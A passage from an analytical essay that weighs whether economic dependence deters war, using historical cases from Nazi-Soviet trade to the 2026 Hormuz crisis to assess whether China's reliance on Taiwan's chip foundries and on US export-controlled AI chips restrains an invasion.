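Thomas's office had earlier pointed to serious economic problems. Weapons and Warfare describes how Field Marshal Keitel told Thomas that such arguments would not influence Hitler, and how Thomas then began to adjust his conclusions. His report of 13 February 1941 predicted that Germany would have much more food and raw materials if it won quickly and captured large stocks intact. He warned that in a longer war it would have to solve problems with transport and oil. Dependence deters a leader only if he expects to lose something by attacking, and Hitler's expectations came partly from people who had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear.

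Supplies were also only part of Hitler's motive. On 21 June he wrote to Mussolini that Britain was holding out because of its hopes in Russia and America, and that he could at least eliminate Russia. He also feared that Moscow would use "extortion" against him while his air force was busy fighting Britain. He mentioned a food base in Ukraine as a further benefit. Copeland's theory that dependent states attack when they expect to lose access fits this case only if Hitler's fear of extortion counts as an expectation of losing trade.

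The trade also helped Germany prepare. Ericson writes that Hitler repeatedly ordered officials to follow the trade agreements closely while the army built up for the invasion. The last rubber train, carrying 2,100 tons, crossed the border only hours before the attack. Schwendemann (1995), in *German-Soviet economic relations at the time of the Hitler-Stalin pact, 1939-1941*, argues that this economic cooperation helps explain why Stalin misjudged Hitler's intentions until the end. A buyer's orders can look the same whether it plans to keep the peace or is stockpiling for war, so large Chinese chip purchases would not by themselves show that Beijing had decided against attacking.

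Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union immediately ended Soviet deliveries. It also closed the railway route for rubber from East Asia, and Germany could not replace that rubber by occupying Ukraine. *Too Little Too Late* (Hayward 2000) describes how Hitler placed his hopes in the Caucasus oil fields in 1942, but the offensive towards them failed.

### Ukrainian engines and the seizure of Crimea

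When the Soviet Union broke up, about 30 percent of its defence industry was in Ukraine, according to *Saving Ukraine's Defense Industry* (McLees and Rumer, 2014). Russia kept buying from these factories. Motor Sich, in Zaporizhia, made engines for most Russian military helicopters, and Zorya-Mashproekt, in Mykolaiv, made gas turbines for warships. Ukrainian factories also supplied more than half the components of Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, and Ukrainian specialists regularly inspected the missiles.

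These supplies made up only 4 to 7 percent of Russia's military imports, but their value is a poor measure of how much Russia would miss them. Russia had already started to reduce its dependence. RANE's *The Hidden Challenges of Modernizing Russia's Military* (2015) reports that the share of Russian helicopters with Ukrainian engines fell from 95 percent in 2007 to 70 percent in 2010. Russia had made no such progress with large naval turbines. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, later said that only Ukraine had assembled them.

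Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014, after protests had driven Ukraine's pro-Russian president from power. It is hard to establish what President Putin expected to happen to the engine supply, because his known statements came after the seizure. Fixygen's *Russia to consider cutting imports of Ukraine military equipment* (2014) reports that on 9 April he proposed a meeting about replacing Ukrainian parts, but told his industry minister to honour existing contracts with Ukrainian companies. Later that month, according to Brennan's *Putin Says Russia Could Survive Suspension of Ukrainian Defense Imports* (2014), Putin said that a break would be catastrophic for Ukraine, which had no other markets for these goods.

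Putin may have hoped that Ukraine could not afford to stop selling. That hope had some basis, since enemies sometimes keep trading, as Russia and Ukraine did with gas transit even after 2022. He also said that Russia's budget could bear the cost of replacing the Ukrainian products. Kyiv Post's *Putin substitution of Ukrainian military imports will take more than 2 years* gives his estimate of the time needed as 18 months to two and a half years, depending on the product. He had an obvious reason to sound confident, so his forecast may have been more optimistic than what his advisers told him.

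Seizing Crimea did not give Russia control of Motor Sich or Zorya-Mashproekt. Ukraine stopped shipping naval turbines in March, according to The Moscow Times' *How the Soviet Union Wrecked Russia's Military Industrial Complex*, and its state arms company halted all exports of military equipment to Russia. In June President Poroshenko banned all military cooperation with Russia.

The cutoff was partial. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that Poroshenko's ban exempted goods with civilian uses, including helicopter engines. Motor Sich reportedly still serviced old engines for Russian customers in 2015, according to *Ukrainian Aircraft Manufacturer Antonov Diversifies Away from Russia*. Even so, a Russian deputy defence minister complained in May 2014 that goods for Russia were piling up at Ukrainian customs posts, about 80 percent of them prepaid. *Russian Troops Back on the Border* reports that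 he saw a problem for Russian helicopter readiness, though Russia also had a stock of Ukrainian parts.

The navy could not solve the problem quickly. It planned to build eight Admiral Gorshkov-class frigates and six smaller Admiral Grigorovich-class ones, all with Ukrainian turbines. The Diplomat (2015) reported that the first two Gorshkovs had their turbines, and that Russia might have received enough for two more and for four Grigoroviches. That would have left six of the 14 ships without turbines. Rogozin expected Russia to finish replacing Ukrainian imports by 2018, and The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Crisis Torpedoes Russia's Naval Expansion* concluded from this that shipbuilding plans would be frozen for at least three years.

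In July 2015 the navy's commander still hoped for Russian turbines in late 2017 or 2018 (TASS, 2015). In April 2017, three years after the cutoff, Rogozin celebrated the launch of Russia's own naval turbine production. Forecast International's *Russia to Begin Producing Naval Engines* (2017) reported that the replacement engines had not yet entered testing.

Replacing Ukrainian helicopter engines also took longer than promised. Russian Defense Policy's *Import Substitution* reported that the Russian design bureau Klimov announced in April 2014 that it would make 300 to 320 a year. Three years later, according to RuAviation's *Russia to complete import substitution program for helicopter engines by 2019*, Russia's state engine corporation planned to make 130 and expected to replace Ukrainian engines fully only by 2019. That was about five years after the cutoff, twice Putin's longest estimate.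 RUSI's *How Ukraine's Defence Industry Can Reduce Russian Geopolitical Influence*, written after Ukraine nationalised Motor Sich, argued that Russia still couldn't produce engines of the same quality.

### Capturing oil fields and capturing factories

Japan and Germany attacked partly because they could seize raw materials along with territory. Pham and Scholten contrast the oil Japan sought with chips, which no invader could secure by conquering a single region. Japan's experience after 1942 suggests that even captured raw materials are worth less than they seem, because the conqueror still has to ship and refine them. But Japan based its decision to attack on what it expected to gain, and Beijing would likewise act on its own estimate of what the fabs are worth.

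This difference limits what the Japanese case can show about export controls. If the United States banned chip sales to China, capturing Taiwan's fabs would give China nothing comparable to the oil fields unless it could run them. China might still want to deprive the United States of chips, as Thompson fears, but that motive had little to do with Japan's decision to attack the American fleet, which was meant to protect its advance on the oil.

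Germany's case is harder for those who want to preserve peace by keeping trade open. Soviet deliveries were large and hard to replace, and Stalin seemed eager to increase them, yet Hitler invaded. Chip sales to China would be a poor safeguard against a leader with similar ambitions. But Xi has shown little sign of such ambitions, and unlike Hitler, he would face nuclear-armed opponents.

Russia's seizure of Crimea is the closest of the three cases to an attack on Taiwan. Russia depended on a few specialised factories in Ukraine that were still supplying it when it attacked, and it captured none of the plants that made the engines and turbines. It took Crimea despite this dependence and accepted years of delay to its warships, which suggests that dependence of this kind is not a strong deterrent.

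Still, Russia had less to lose than China would. The missing turbines delayed part of a naval programme, whereas AI chips matter to a large and growing part of China's economy. Klimov had already designed the helicopter engine that Russia chose as a replacement, so Russian engineers did not have to design one from scratch. Russia also took Crimea with very little fighting, and invading Taiwan would be a far larger operation. Russia's experience is strong evidence that needing a neighbour's factories is not enough to prevent an attack, but it doesn't show that the need has no deterrent effect.

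Dependence also deters less when an attacker, like Russia, is too optimistic about replacing what it loses. Suppose losing a supply does the same harm each year until the attacker finds a replacement. If a government expects this to take two and a half years and it really takes five, only half of the total harm could have deterred it. China could depend on Taiwan as heavily as Thompson would like and still be undeterred if its leaders believed that SMIC was about to catch up.

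Like Copeland's list of crises and wars, these three cases leave out every conflict that dependence prevented, so they cannot show how often it prevents war. For example, of 100 serious disputes in which one side relies on the other for something vital, 20 might have ended in war without that reliance. If dependence halves that number, 10 wars still happen. A historian who studies only those 10 will find that dependence failed every time and miss the 10 wars it prevented.

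Japan may have shown the restraint that such a historian would miss in the years before the embargo. For four years after the start of its war in China, Japan left the Dutch East Indies alone while it could buy American oil, and officials in Washington thought that an embargo would make an attack on the islands more likely. But Japan was also busy in China, and the islands had the backing of an independent government in the Netherlands until Germany overran the country in May 1940. It is impossible to tell how much of Japan's restraint was due to the oil.

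## Wartime supplies and routes on which both sides relied

Sweden and Switzerland are better cases for studying restraint than Japan, because Germany relied on both countries during the Second World War and invaded neither. Combatants in two recent wars also had reason to spare a supply route. Russian gas kept crossing Ukraine for almost three years after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but Iran attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 even though it needed the strait for its own oil.

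### Swedish ore and ball bearings

Germany got about two fifths of its iron from Swedish ore in 1939. Fritz, in *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II*, gives two reasons why German leaders valued this ore so highly. It was rich in iron, so using it saved about 2 million tons of coal a year, along with furnace capacity and labour. Germany also needed the ore's low-phosphorus grades to make high-quality steel and weapons, and could get them only from Sweden.

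| Year | Iron from Swedish ore (million tons) | Germany's total supply (million tons) | Swedish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 41% |
| 1941 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 27% |
| 1943 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 27% |
| 1944 | 2.6 | 11.0 | 24% |

Sweden also sold Germany ball bearings, which let the moving parts of engines and vehicles turn smoothly. These exports grew from 1,650 tons in 1939 to 6,129 tons in 1943, and the US National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets* calls them vitally important to Germany. Britain needed them too. *The Economics of Neutrality* (Golson, 2011) describes how British crews smuggled bearings out of Sweden on armed boats and in converted military aircraft, while the United States supplied Sweden with petrol in return.

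Golson explains Sweden's survival with a simple model. A country at war compares X, the net benefit of invading a neutral country, with Z, the value of the concessions it gets while that country stays neutral. It invades when

**X > Z**

A neutral government therefore tries to offer just enough to keep Z above X. This is the earlier decision rule in another form, with X corresponding to U + S + D − C and Z to L, the supply the attacker would lose.

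Swedish trade fits the model fairly well. After Germany occupied Denmark and Norway in April 1940, Sweden had almost no other source of coal. By August 1941 it was paying more than twice as much for German coal and coke as in 1938, while the price of its iron ore had barely changed. It also let German soldiers use its railways and gave Germany credit. As Germany weakened, Sweden conceded less. Under Allied pressure it agreed to cut its ore exports from 10 million to 7 million tons for 1944, though it kept supplying the low-phosphorus grades in full. It also cut its ball bearing exports but, without the Allies' knowledge, made up for this by sending Germany more of the steel and machines needed to make them.

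Sweden's survival doesn't prove that its concessions saved it. It was also better armed than some of its neighbours, with about 400,000 soldiers before the war, compared with 56,000 in Norway. Germany invaded Belgium despite its 600,000 soldiers, so a large army was not always enough, but Belgium lay on the way to France. Golson doesn't separate the effects of Sweden's trade from those of its army and location.

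Changes in Germany's need for Swedish ore provide a rough test of whether that need protected Sweden. After Germany conquered France and Luxembourg, it controlled much more ore, and Sweden's share of its supply fell to 27 percent. Germany still did not attack Sweden. Its need for the low-phosphorus grades, which remained irreplaceable, may explain this. But Germany was also getting the ore without fighting for it, and from June 1941 most of its army was in the Soviet Union.

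Trade between Sweden and Germany collapsed in autumn 1944, leaving Germany with far less to lose by attacking Sweden. Thompson and McKinney fear that China would likewise have far less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it had no access to the island's chips. Germany did not attack Sweden, but it was already retreating on several fronts and could hardly have opened another. A cutoff is dangerous only if the country that loses its supply is still able to attack.

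### How the ore route brought war to Norway

Germany's dependence on Swedish ore, which may have protected Sweden, helped bring the war to Norway. Because Sweden's northern ports froze in winter, much of the ore went by rail to the Norwegian port of Narvik and then by ship down the coast. Britain and France wanted to stop these shipments. Their leaders met in London on 28 March 1940 to discuss putting more economic pressure on Germany, according to an encyclopedia article copied on Knowledge (XXG). British ships laid mines in Norwegian waters on 8 April, and Germany invaded Norway and Denmark the next day.

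Securing the Swedish ore was one of three aims that Hitler's directive of 1 March had given the operation. The others were to keep the British out of Scandinavia and to gain better bases for the navy and air force. Still, the ore trade between Sweden and Germany helped put Norway in danger.

The invasion also reduced Germany's need to attack Sweden. German forces in Denmark and Norway cut off most of Sweden's trade with the West, which had made up 70 percent of its foreign trade before the war. German trade officials could then get through negotiation much of what an occupation would have given them.

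In the Taiwan case, the closest parallel to Germany is the United States rather than China. Germany fought in Norway partly to protect a supply of ore that the Allies wanted to cut off, and Addison expected the United States to defend Taiwan for a similar reason. Norway shows that a country may go to war to protect a supply it needs. But the Allies were more eager to cut off the ore because they knew how much it mattered to Germany.

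### Swiss railways and Swiss francs

Switzerland controlled two railway routes between Germany and Italy, through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels. Italy depended on imported coal, and three quarters of it came by sea until the summer of 1940, when the British blockade forced the coal onto the railways. *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), the final report of the Independent Commission of Experts, an official inquiry, states that Swiss railways carried 12 percent of Italy's coal imports in 1938 and 51 percent in 1941. By 1944 their share was 62 percent of a much smaller total.

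Destroying the tunnels would have been a serious blow. According to the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger (2016), Gottlieb Duttweiler, the founder of the Swiss retailer Migros, wrote to the army's commander to suggest blowing up the Gotthard Tunnel. He calculated that an average of 26 coal trains a day used it, each with about 50 wagons carrying 15 tons apiece, or almost 20,000 tons a day. The Brenner Pass, which Germany controlled, carried about a quarter as much.

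The Swiss army planned to leave light forces near the borders and defend the Alps, where the tunnels were. *The Swiss “War”*, a newspaper account from 1945, describes the aim as making the losses from an attack so heavy that conquest would be "barren". An invader would have had to fight for railways it could already use, and might have ended up with blocked tunnels.

It is less clear that this threat held Germany back. Between July and October 1940 Switzerland reduced its active forces from about 450,000 soldiers to 150,000, and a German military study that October assumed that the country would surrender quickly. German officers had drawn up plans of attack after the fall of France, but Germany never carried them out. If they expected an easy victory, fear of the Swiss army cannot fully explain why. Fear of losing the tunnels might, since even a weak army can set off explosives. But the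 Independent Commission of Experts found that Swiss officials never used the coal traffic as leverage in economic negotiations, because they didn't want to risk a conflict with Germany.

Germany also needed Swiss francs, which could be exchanged freely, because few foreign suppliers would accept German currency. During the war, Germany sold the Swiss National Bank gold worth about 1.2 billion francs, much of it looted, and spent the francs on goods such as tungsten from Spain and Portugal.

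A letter from November 1940 reports the view of Emil Puhl, vice-president of Germany's central bank, that the convertible franc was "a reason for leaving Switzerland free". But Puhl was a banker, and there is no evidence that Hitler or his generals gave his view much weight. The Swiss National Bank's directors claimed that their gold purchases had helped prevent an attack only after the war, when they needed to justify the purchases. The inquiry accepts that the purchases may have helped prevent an attack but doubts that this was the directors' main reason for making them.

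Experts still disagree about why Germany never attacked Switzerland, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit*. The inquiry mainly credits luck and the Allies' success. Dependence probably helped, because Germany had little reason to hurry. Many Swiss people expected Hitler to turn their country into a vassal state eventually, but he could wait until he had defeated Britain and the Soviet Union. If Germany gained little by attacking at once, U was small, and even a modest supply loss could have been enough to deter it. Beijing has so far been willing to wait over Taiwan as well.

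Near the end of the war, German forces planned to blow up the Simplon Tunnel, which they had relied on for years, but Italian partisans burned the explosives first (Swiss National Museum, 2020). Germany was losing northern Italy, so an intact tunnel would soon have been more useful to its enemies than to Germany. In the decision rule, L had fallen and D had risen. Thompson expects the same changes if the United States cuts China off from TSMC.

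### Russian gas through Ukraine

Before the 2022 invasion, Russia and Ukraine both made money from Russian gas sent across Ukraine to European customers. Under a five-year contract they signed in December 2019, Ukraine carried 148 billion cubic metres of gas and received about $6.2 billion, according to *Ukraine officially stops transit of Russian gas*.

This did not stop Russia from invading. Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, when it had fewer ways to send gas around Ukraine. According to the Kennan Institute, pipelines under the Black Sea and the Baltic and through Belarus reduced Ukraine's importance as a gas route. Ukraine carried 141 billion cubic metres in 1998 but only 56 billion in 2020, and by then the Nord Stream and TurkStream projects alone could carry more than 80 billion. Russia could therefore have expected to keep most of its European sales even if the Ukrainian route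 closed. The invasion is thus a weak test of whether dependence on a route can prevent a war, though it does show that a state with alternative routes may attack.

Russian gas kept flowing through Ukraine to Europe even as Russian troops advanced into the country (Arhirova and Kozlowska, 2025, *Ukraine has now stopped helping Russian gas flow to Europe*). Ukraine carried about 15 billion cubic metres in both 2023 and 2024. Either side could have stopped the flow, Russia by ceasing to pump and Ukraine by closing its valves. Ukraine earned fees and avoided angering European countries that supported its defence but still bought the gas. Russia needed the route more than it had expected because its other direct pipelines to the European Union had all stopped in 2022, according to BOFIT's *Russia's natural gas and oil exports facing new challenges* (2025). In 2024, nearly half of the Russian gas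 that reached Europe by pipeline went through Ukraine, the Kyiv Independent reported.

The restraint covered gas transit but not the rest of the gas industry. Russian missiles hit Ukrainian gas storage sites in spring 2024. That August, Ukrainian troops captured Sudzha, the Russian border town where the gas entered Ukraine, but the gas kept flowing. Each side was thus able to fight without disabling a route it wanted to keep open.

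Ukraine finally closed the route by refusing to renew the contract, which expired on 1 January 2025. NS Energy put Ukraine's losses at up to $1 billion a year in fees and Gazprom's at around $5 billion a year in revenue. The imbalance was probably similar earlier in the war, but by 2025 Europe had replaced most Russian gas with Norwegian gas and liquefied gas from the United States and Qatar, so closing the route did less harm to Ukraine's supporters. While those supporters still needed the gas, their dependence protected the pipeline more than Ukraine's income from it did.

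### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

Before 2026 about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route into the Persian Gulf. The world's dependence on the strait did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking Iran on 28 February. The consequences reached the United States, where by July rising prices had become a problem for President Trump's party before the November elections, according to Fortune (2026).

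Iran responded by attacking ships with drones, missiles and small boats. Brookings explains that Iran didn't have to block the strait physically, because insurance became unaffordable or unavailable and crews refused to sail. PBS reported that at least 89 ships crossed in the first half of March. At the pre-war rate of 100 to 135 a day, between 1,500 and 2,000 would have crossed.

Iran also relied on the strait, but it attacked other countries' ships while continuing to send out its own. Lister, writing for CNN, concluded that Washington had miscalculated if it had counted on Iran holding back for fear of blocking its own exports. Iran exported 13.7 million barrels of crude oil in roughly the first twelve days of the war, according to Reuters' *Iranian oil flows through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In March it exported 1.84 million barrels a day, about a tenth more than its 2025 average, according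 to figures from the data firm Kpler reported by RTÉ.

Iran's dependence on the Strait of Hormuz did not make it keep the strait open for others. Dependence restrains an attacker only if it cannot harm others without harming itself. Iran could spare its own trade by choosing which ships to attack, but a missile that destroys a fab ends that fab's supply to every customer, including the attacker.

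The needs of Iran's customers also had a limited effect. China is the largest buyer of Iranian oil, which gave Iran a reason to keep its own tankers moving. But China also buys oil from other Gulf states, and Iran blocked much of that supply. Kuwait was hit especially hard because it has no significant export route other than the Strait of Hormuz, while the United Arab Emirates could send some of its oil through a pipeline.

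The United States ended Iran's exemption in April, when it moved to blockade Iranian oil, though Iran already had more than 180 million barrels at sea, about a hundred days of exports at the March rate. By June tankers were carrying Kuwaiti oil through the strait under American military protection and transferring it to other ships outside (Fortune, 2026). In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to halt all energy exports from the Middle East in response to the blockade. In August Ma (2026) reported in *Iran's oil is trapped* that Iran's exports were stuck while its rivals' were about to surge, and that Iran might do whatever it took to break the blockade.

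The July threat fits the argument that a state with less to lose is more dangerous. But Iran had been attacking other countries' oil since the war began, when its own exports were doing well, so being able to export had not restrained it much. The blockade may have made Iran more willing to escalate, or it may only have given Iran something new to bargain over.

On 1 March, Iranian drones also struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power to equipment, and Kahn (2026) reported failures in banking and payment services.

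As far as is known, Iran did not benefit from these data centres, so it lost nothing by hitting them. It was already at war with the United States, so the strikes added less risk than they would have in peacetime. The strikes are good evidence that data centres can become targets during a war, but for these reasons they do little to show that a country would start one to destroy a rival's computing power.

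### What a foundry could expect

A government's need for a supply can fail to prevent a war and still protect the asset that provides it during the war, as happened with the Ukrainian pipeline. When the government decides whether to go to war, the prospect of losing that supply is only one consideration among many. Once the war has begun, one factory's fate usually has little effect on whether the government achieves its political aim or on most of what it loses by fighting, so the decision to destroy or spare the factory depends much more on what the government hopes to get from it.

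A foundry is less likely than a pipeline to keep operating during an invasion. Gas pipelines run mostly underground and need few deliveries from abroad, while a foundry needs a steady supply of electricity, chemicals and parts, and the packaging lines need imported memory. Taiwan would also have to keep selling to the country invading it. Ukraine similarly carried Russian gas, but that only brought Russia money, while chips could go into Chinese weapons.

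The fabs would be more likely to stay open if China imposed a quarantine that let chips through, much as Iran let its own oil out, because China would then have good reason to keep the fabs working. But the American blockade of Iran suggests that Washington might respond by stopping Taiwan's chips from reaching China. Beijing would then have less reason to let the chips reach anyone else.

Even in an invasion, China might spare fabs that had stopped working if it hoped to use them later. Suppose that V is what the fabs would be worth to China if they survived and supplied it again, whether it bought the chips or owned the plants, and that r is the chance of this happening. If the strike itself costs little, China spares the fabs when their expected worth exceeds the denial value D:

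**rV > D**

With the earlier invented numbers, V is 30 and D is 10 for a China that depends on the foundries, so it spares them if it thinks its chance of using them again is more than one in three. If the United States has cut China off, V is 10 and D is 25, and China would gain by destroying the foundries even if it were sure they would supply it again at the old, restricted level. It would spare them only if it hoped to get much more from them, for instance by running captured fabs itself.

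U and C do not appear in this calculation, so China's dependence could affect whether the fabs survive a war even if Beijing wants Taiwan too badly for dependence to deter it from starting one. Thompson's warning about cutting China off is more convincing for a deliberate strike during a war than for the decision to start one. Selling chips to China would still not make the fabs safe, because they could be damaged in the fighting, and any plan by Taiwan or the United States to disable them would lower r and give China less reason to spare them.

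## Can a rival be kept dependent?

Chip sales can restrain China only as long as it needs the chips. But a government that fears a cutoff has good reason to build its own supply, and since 2019 the United States has repeatedly given China grounds for that fear.

### How economic hubs become weapons

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the idea of weaponized interdependence in a 2019 article in *International Security*. They start from how economic networks grow. A bank that wants to send money abroad joins SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, because most other banks already belong to it. Each new member makes SWIFT more useful to the next, so it becomes a hub that almost every bank needs, even if nobody planned this for strategic reasons.

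A hub gives power to any government that can give orders to the companies running it. Such a government can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. The government can also shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, after pressure from Washington, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

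TSMC became a hub in a similar way. Large orders help it find and fix defects and pay for the next generation of fabs, which attract more orders. Its fabs are in Taiwan but use American machines and software, so Washington can require TSMC to refuse certain customers as a condition of using that technology.

Farrell and Newman expected governments that feared becoming targets to try to leave a network or reshape it. Leaving is expensive because the hub is usually the cheapest and best supplier, so most governments put up with their dependence until a cutoff seems likely. When a country's leading company is cut off, the whole country starts to see a cutoff as likely.

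An American chip ban and a war over Taiwan would cut China off from many of the same chips. Whatever China builds to survive a ban would therefore also help it survive a war, which weakens the protection Taiwan gets from China's dependence. Dependence deters an attack only if the rival needs the supplier, and the rival will accept that need only if it trusts the supplier not to exploit it.

### Restrictions from 2019 to 2026

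| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | United States | Requires licences for American exports to Huawei |
| May 2020 | United States | Stops foundries that use American tools from making Huawei's chips; TSMC's deliveries end in September |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | United States | Extends the rules to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
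| December 2024 | United States | Restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | United States | Halts sales of Nvidia's H20 |
| June 2025 | Taiwan | Requires permits for exports to Huawei and SMIC |
| July 2025 | United States | Lets H20 sales resume |
| July to September 2025 | China | Questions Nvidia about the H20's security and discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | United States | Announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
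| January 2026 | United States | Begins reviewing H200 applications one by one |
| July to August 2026 | China | Lets in limited numbers of H200s |
| November 2026 | United States | Restricts foreign data centres that rent American chips to Chinese companies |

The 2020 rule did the most to show China how exposed it was. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, accounting for about a seventh of the foundry's sales. Huawei designed good chips and bought them from a Taiwanese company, but Washington could still cut off the supply within four months because TSMC could not run its fabs without American tools.

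Access to chips could change quickly, as it did with the H20, which had fast memory but less than a sixth of the H200's peak calculating speed. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. A Chinese company that planned a data centre around the H20 in March would have had to replan it in April and again in July.

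Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025. TSMC was already refusing Huawei's orders under the American rules, so the listing had more effect on Taiwanese firms that sell materials and equipment or help build fabs. The listing may therefore have prolonged China's need for foreign chips, which is what Pottinger wants from such restrictions.

The H200 arrangement is the closest Washington has come to Thompson's proposal. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, where they face a 25 percent tariff before going on to China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, pressed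 his staff to approve sales faster.

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales of the H200 and related chips then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

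### Beijing's own limits on foreign chips

By the summer of 2026 the main obstacle to H200 sales was the Chinese government. Chinese officials had turned against the H20 a year earlier. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television that the United States aimed to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times later reported that the remark had offended senior Chinese officials and contributed to their campaign against the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden means of tracking it or switching it off. Nvidia denied that it did.

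Farrell and Newman's theory explains both reactions. The regulator asked about surveillance and remote control, and Lutnick had said the purpose of the sale was dependence. Smith was right to doubt that Beijing would cooperate with a plan announced in those terms.

China handled the H200 more flexibly but kept the numbers low. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If all ten companies had the full allowance, Washington would have permitted a million chips. Beijing was considering a total below 200,000, according to a July report by The Information cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. By November several large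 internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The same story, citing two unnamed people, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of sales covered all of them, each would have sold for $4,000, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the stock was smaller than reported. But even if the stock was half that size, Beijing was keeping out far more chips than it let in.

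It might also explain why Nvidia stopped, since there is little point in sending more chips to a warehouse. Scrutiny of Jensen Huang's ties to a Chinese executive may also have made the trade politically awkward. Nvidia can afford to give it up, because the licensed sales to China made up only about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter.

Chinese regulators are also considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at overseas foundries, including Taiwan's TSMC. Sherry Hsiao describes the proposal in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, and takes it as a sign that Beijing already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan's help.

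American rules already bar Huawei from using TSMC, so the proposal would affect Huawei only if Washington let it back in, as Thompson wants. Beijing would then be refusing the part of his offer that he relies on most to keep China dependent on Taiwan. But regulators often consider rules they never adopt, and this one could be partly a warning to companies that have been slow to order from Chinese fabs.

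A government that refuses chips in peacetime probably does not regard their loss as a disaster. This suggests that Beijing places a lower value on L, the supply China would lose by attacking in the earlier decision rule, than the chips' usefulness to Chinese companies would imply. But Beijing may instead be accepting a shortage now because it thinks a later cutoff would hurt badly. In that case, L is still large today and Beijing is trying to reduce it.

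### What China can make for itself

SMIC has supplied Huawei since TSMC stopped, but its technology is years behind TSMC's. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, five years after TSMC began volume production of its own 7-nanometre chips. In December 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had made a newer Huawei phone chip with an improved version of that process. The circuits were still less densely packed than in TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which dates from 2020. SMIC has therefore kept improving without EUV machines, but it has not obviously narrowed TSMC's lead.

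Huawei's AI chips have also depended more on Taiwan than their label suggests. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend processor. A Chinese design company had apparently ordered the dies and passed them on, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million this way. Huawei was still using TSMC dies four years after the cutoff, so figures for its past output overstate what SMIC can produce.

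Estimates of Huawei's current output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The supply of memory may limit Huawei's output more than SMIC's manufacturing does. Since the December 2024 rule, Huawei has had to rely largely on stockpiled South Korean memory and on Chinese suppliers that are still learning to make this kind of memory.

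If the reports are right, there are about as many H200s in the Hong Kong warehouses as Huawei planned to make of its main AI chip, the 910C, in all of 2026. The H200 is also more useful for training AI models, and Chinese chips have yet to match it, according to AsiaOne. Beijing would be unlikely to turn the H200s away if it only wanted as much computing power as possible in the next year or two.

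China is much closer to supplying its own older chips than advanced ones. SMIC and other Chinese foundries make older chips in large numbers for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, using machines that export controls mostly don't cover. A war would interrupt supplies from Taiwan, but Chinese factories could often switch to domestic chips.

Chinese companies can still have TSMC make their most advanced phone and computer chips. In 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. American rules allow this because the chip has too few transistors to count as an AI chip. Customers in China accounted for about 11 percent of TSMC's revenue in both 2022 and 2024. Total revenue grew between those years, so their spending rose despite the controls. China imported about $385 billion of chips of all kinds in 2024, and Taiwan was its largest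 supplier.

That sum overstates what Chinese consumers and companies would miss, because factories in China put many of the chips into phones and laptops for export. But a government also cares about the jobs in those factories. Arguments about AI chips can therefore make China's dependence seem narrower than it is. China would still have a good deal to lose in Taiwan if Washington ended all sales of AI chips to it.

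### Smuggled and rented computing

Chinese companies get much of their AI compute through channels that official trade figures miss, and judging by prices, they want more. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one AsiaOne source. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not let China buy, cost more than 20 million yuan.

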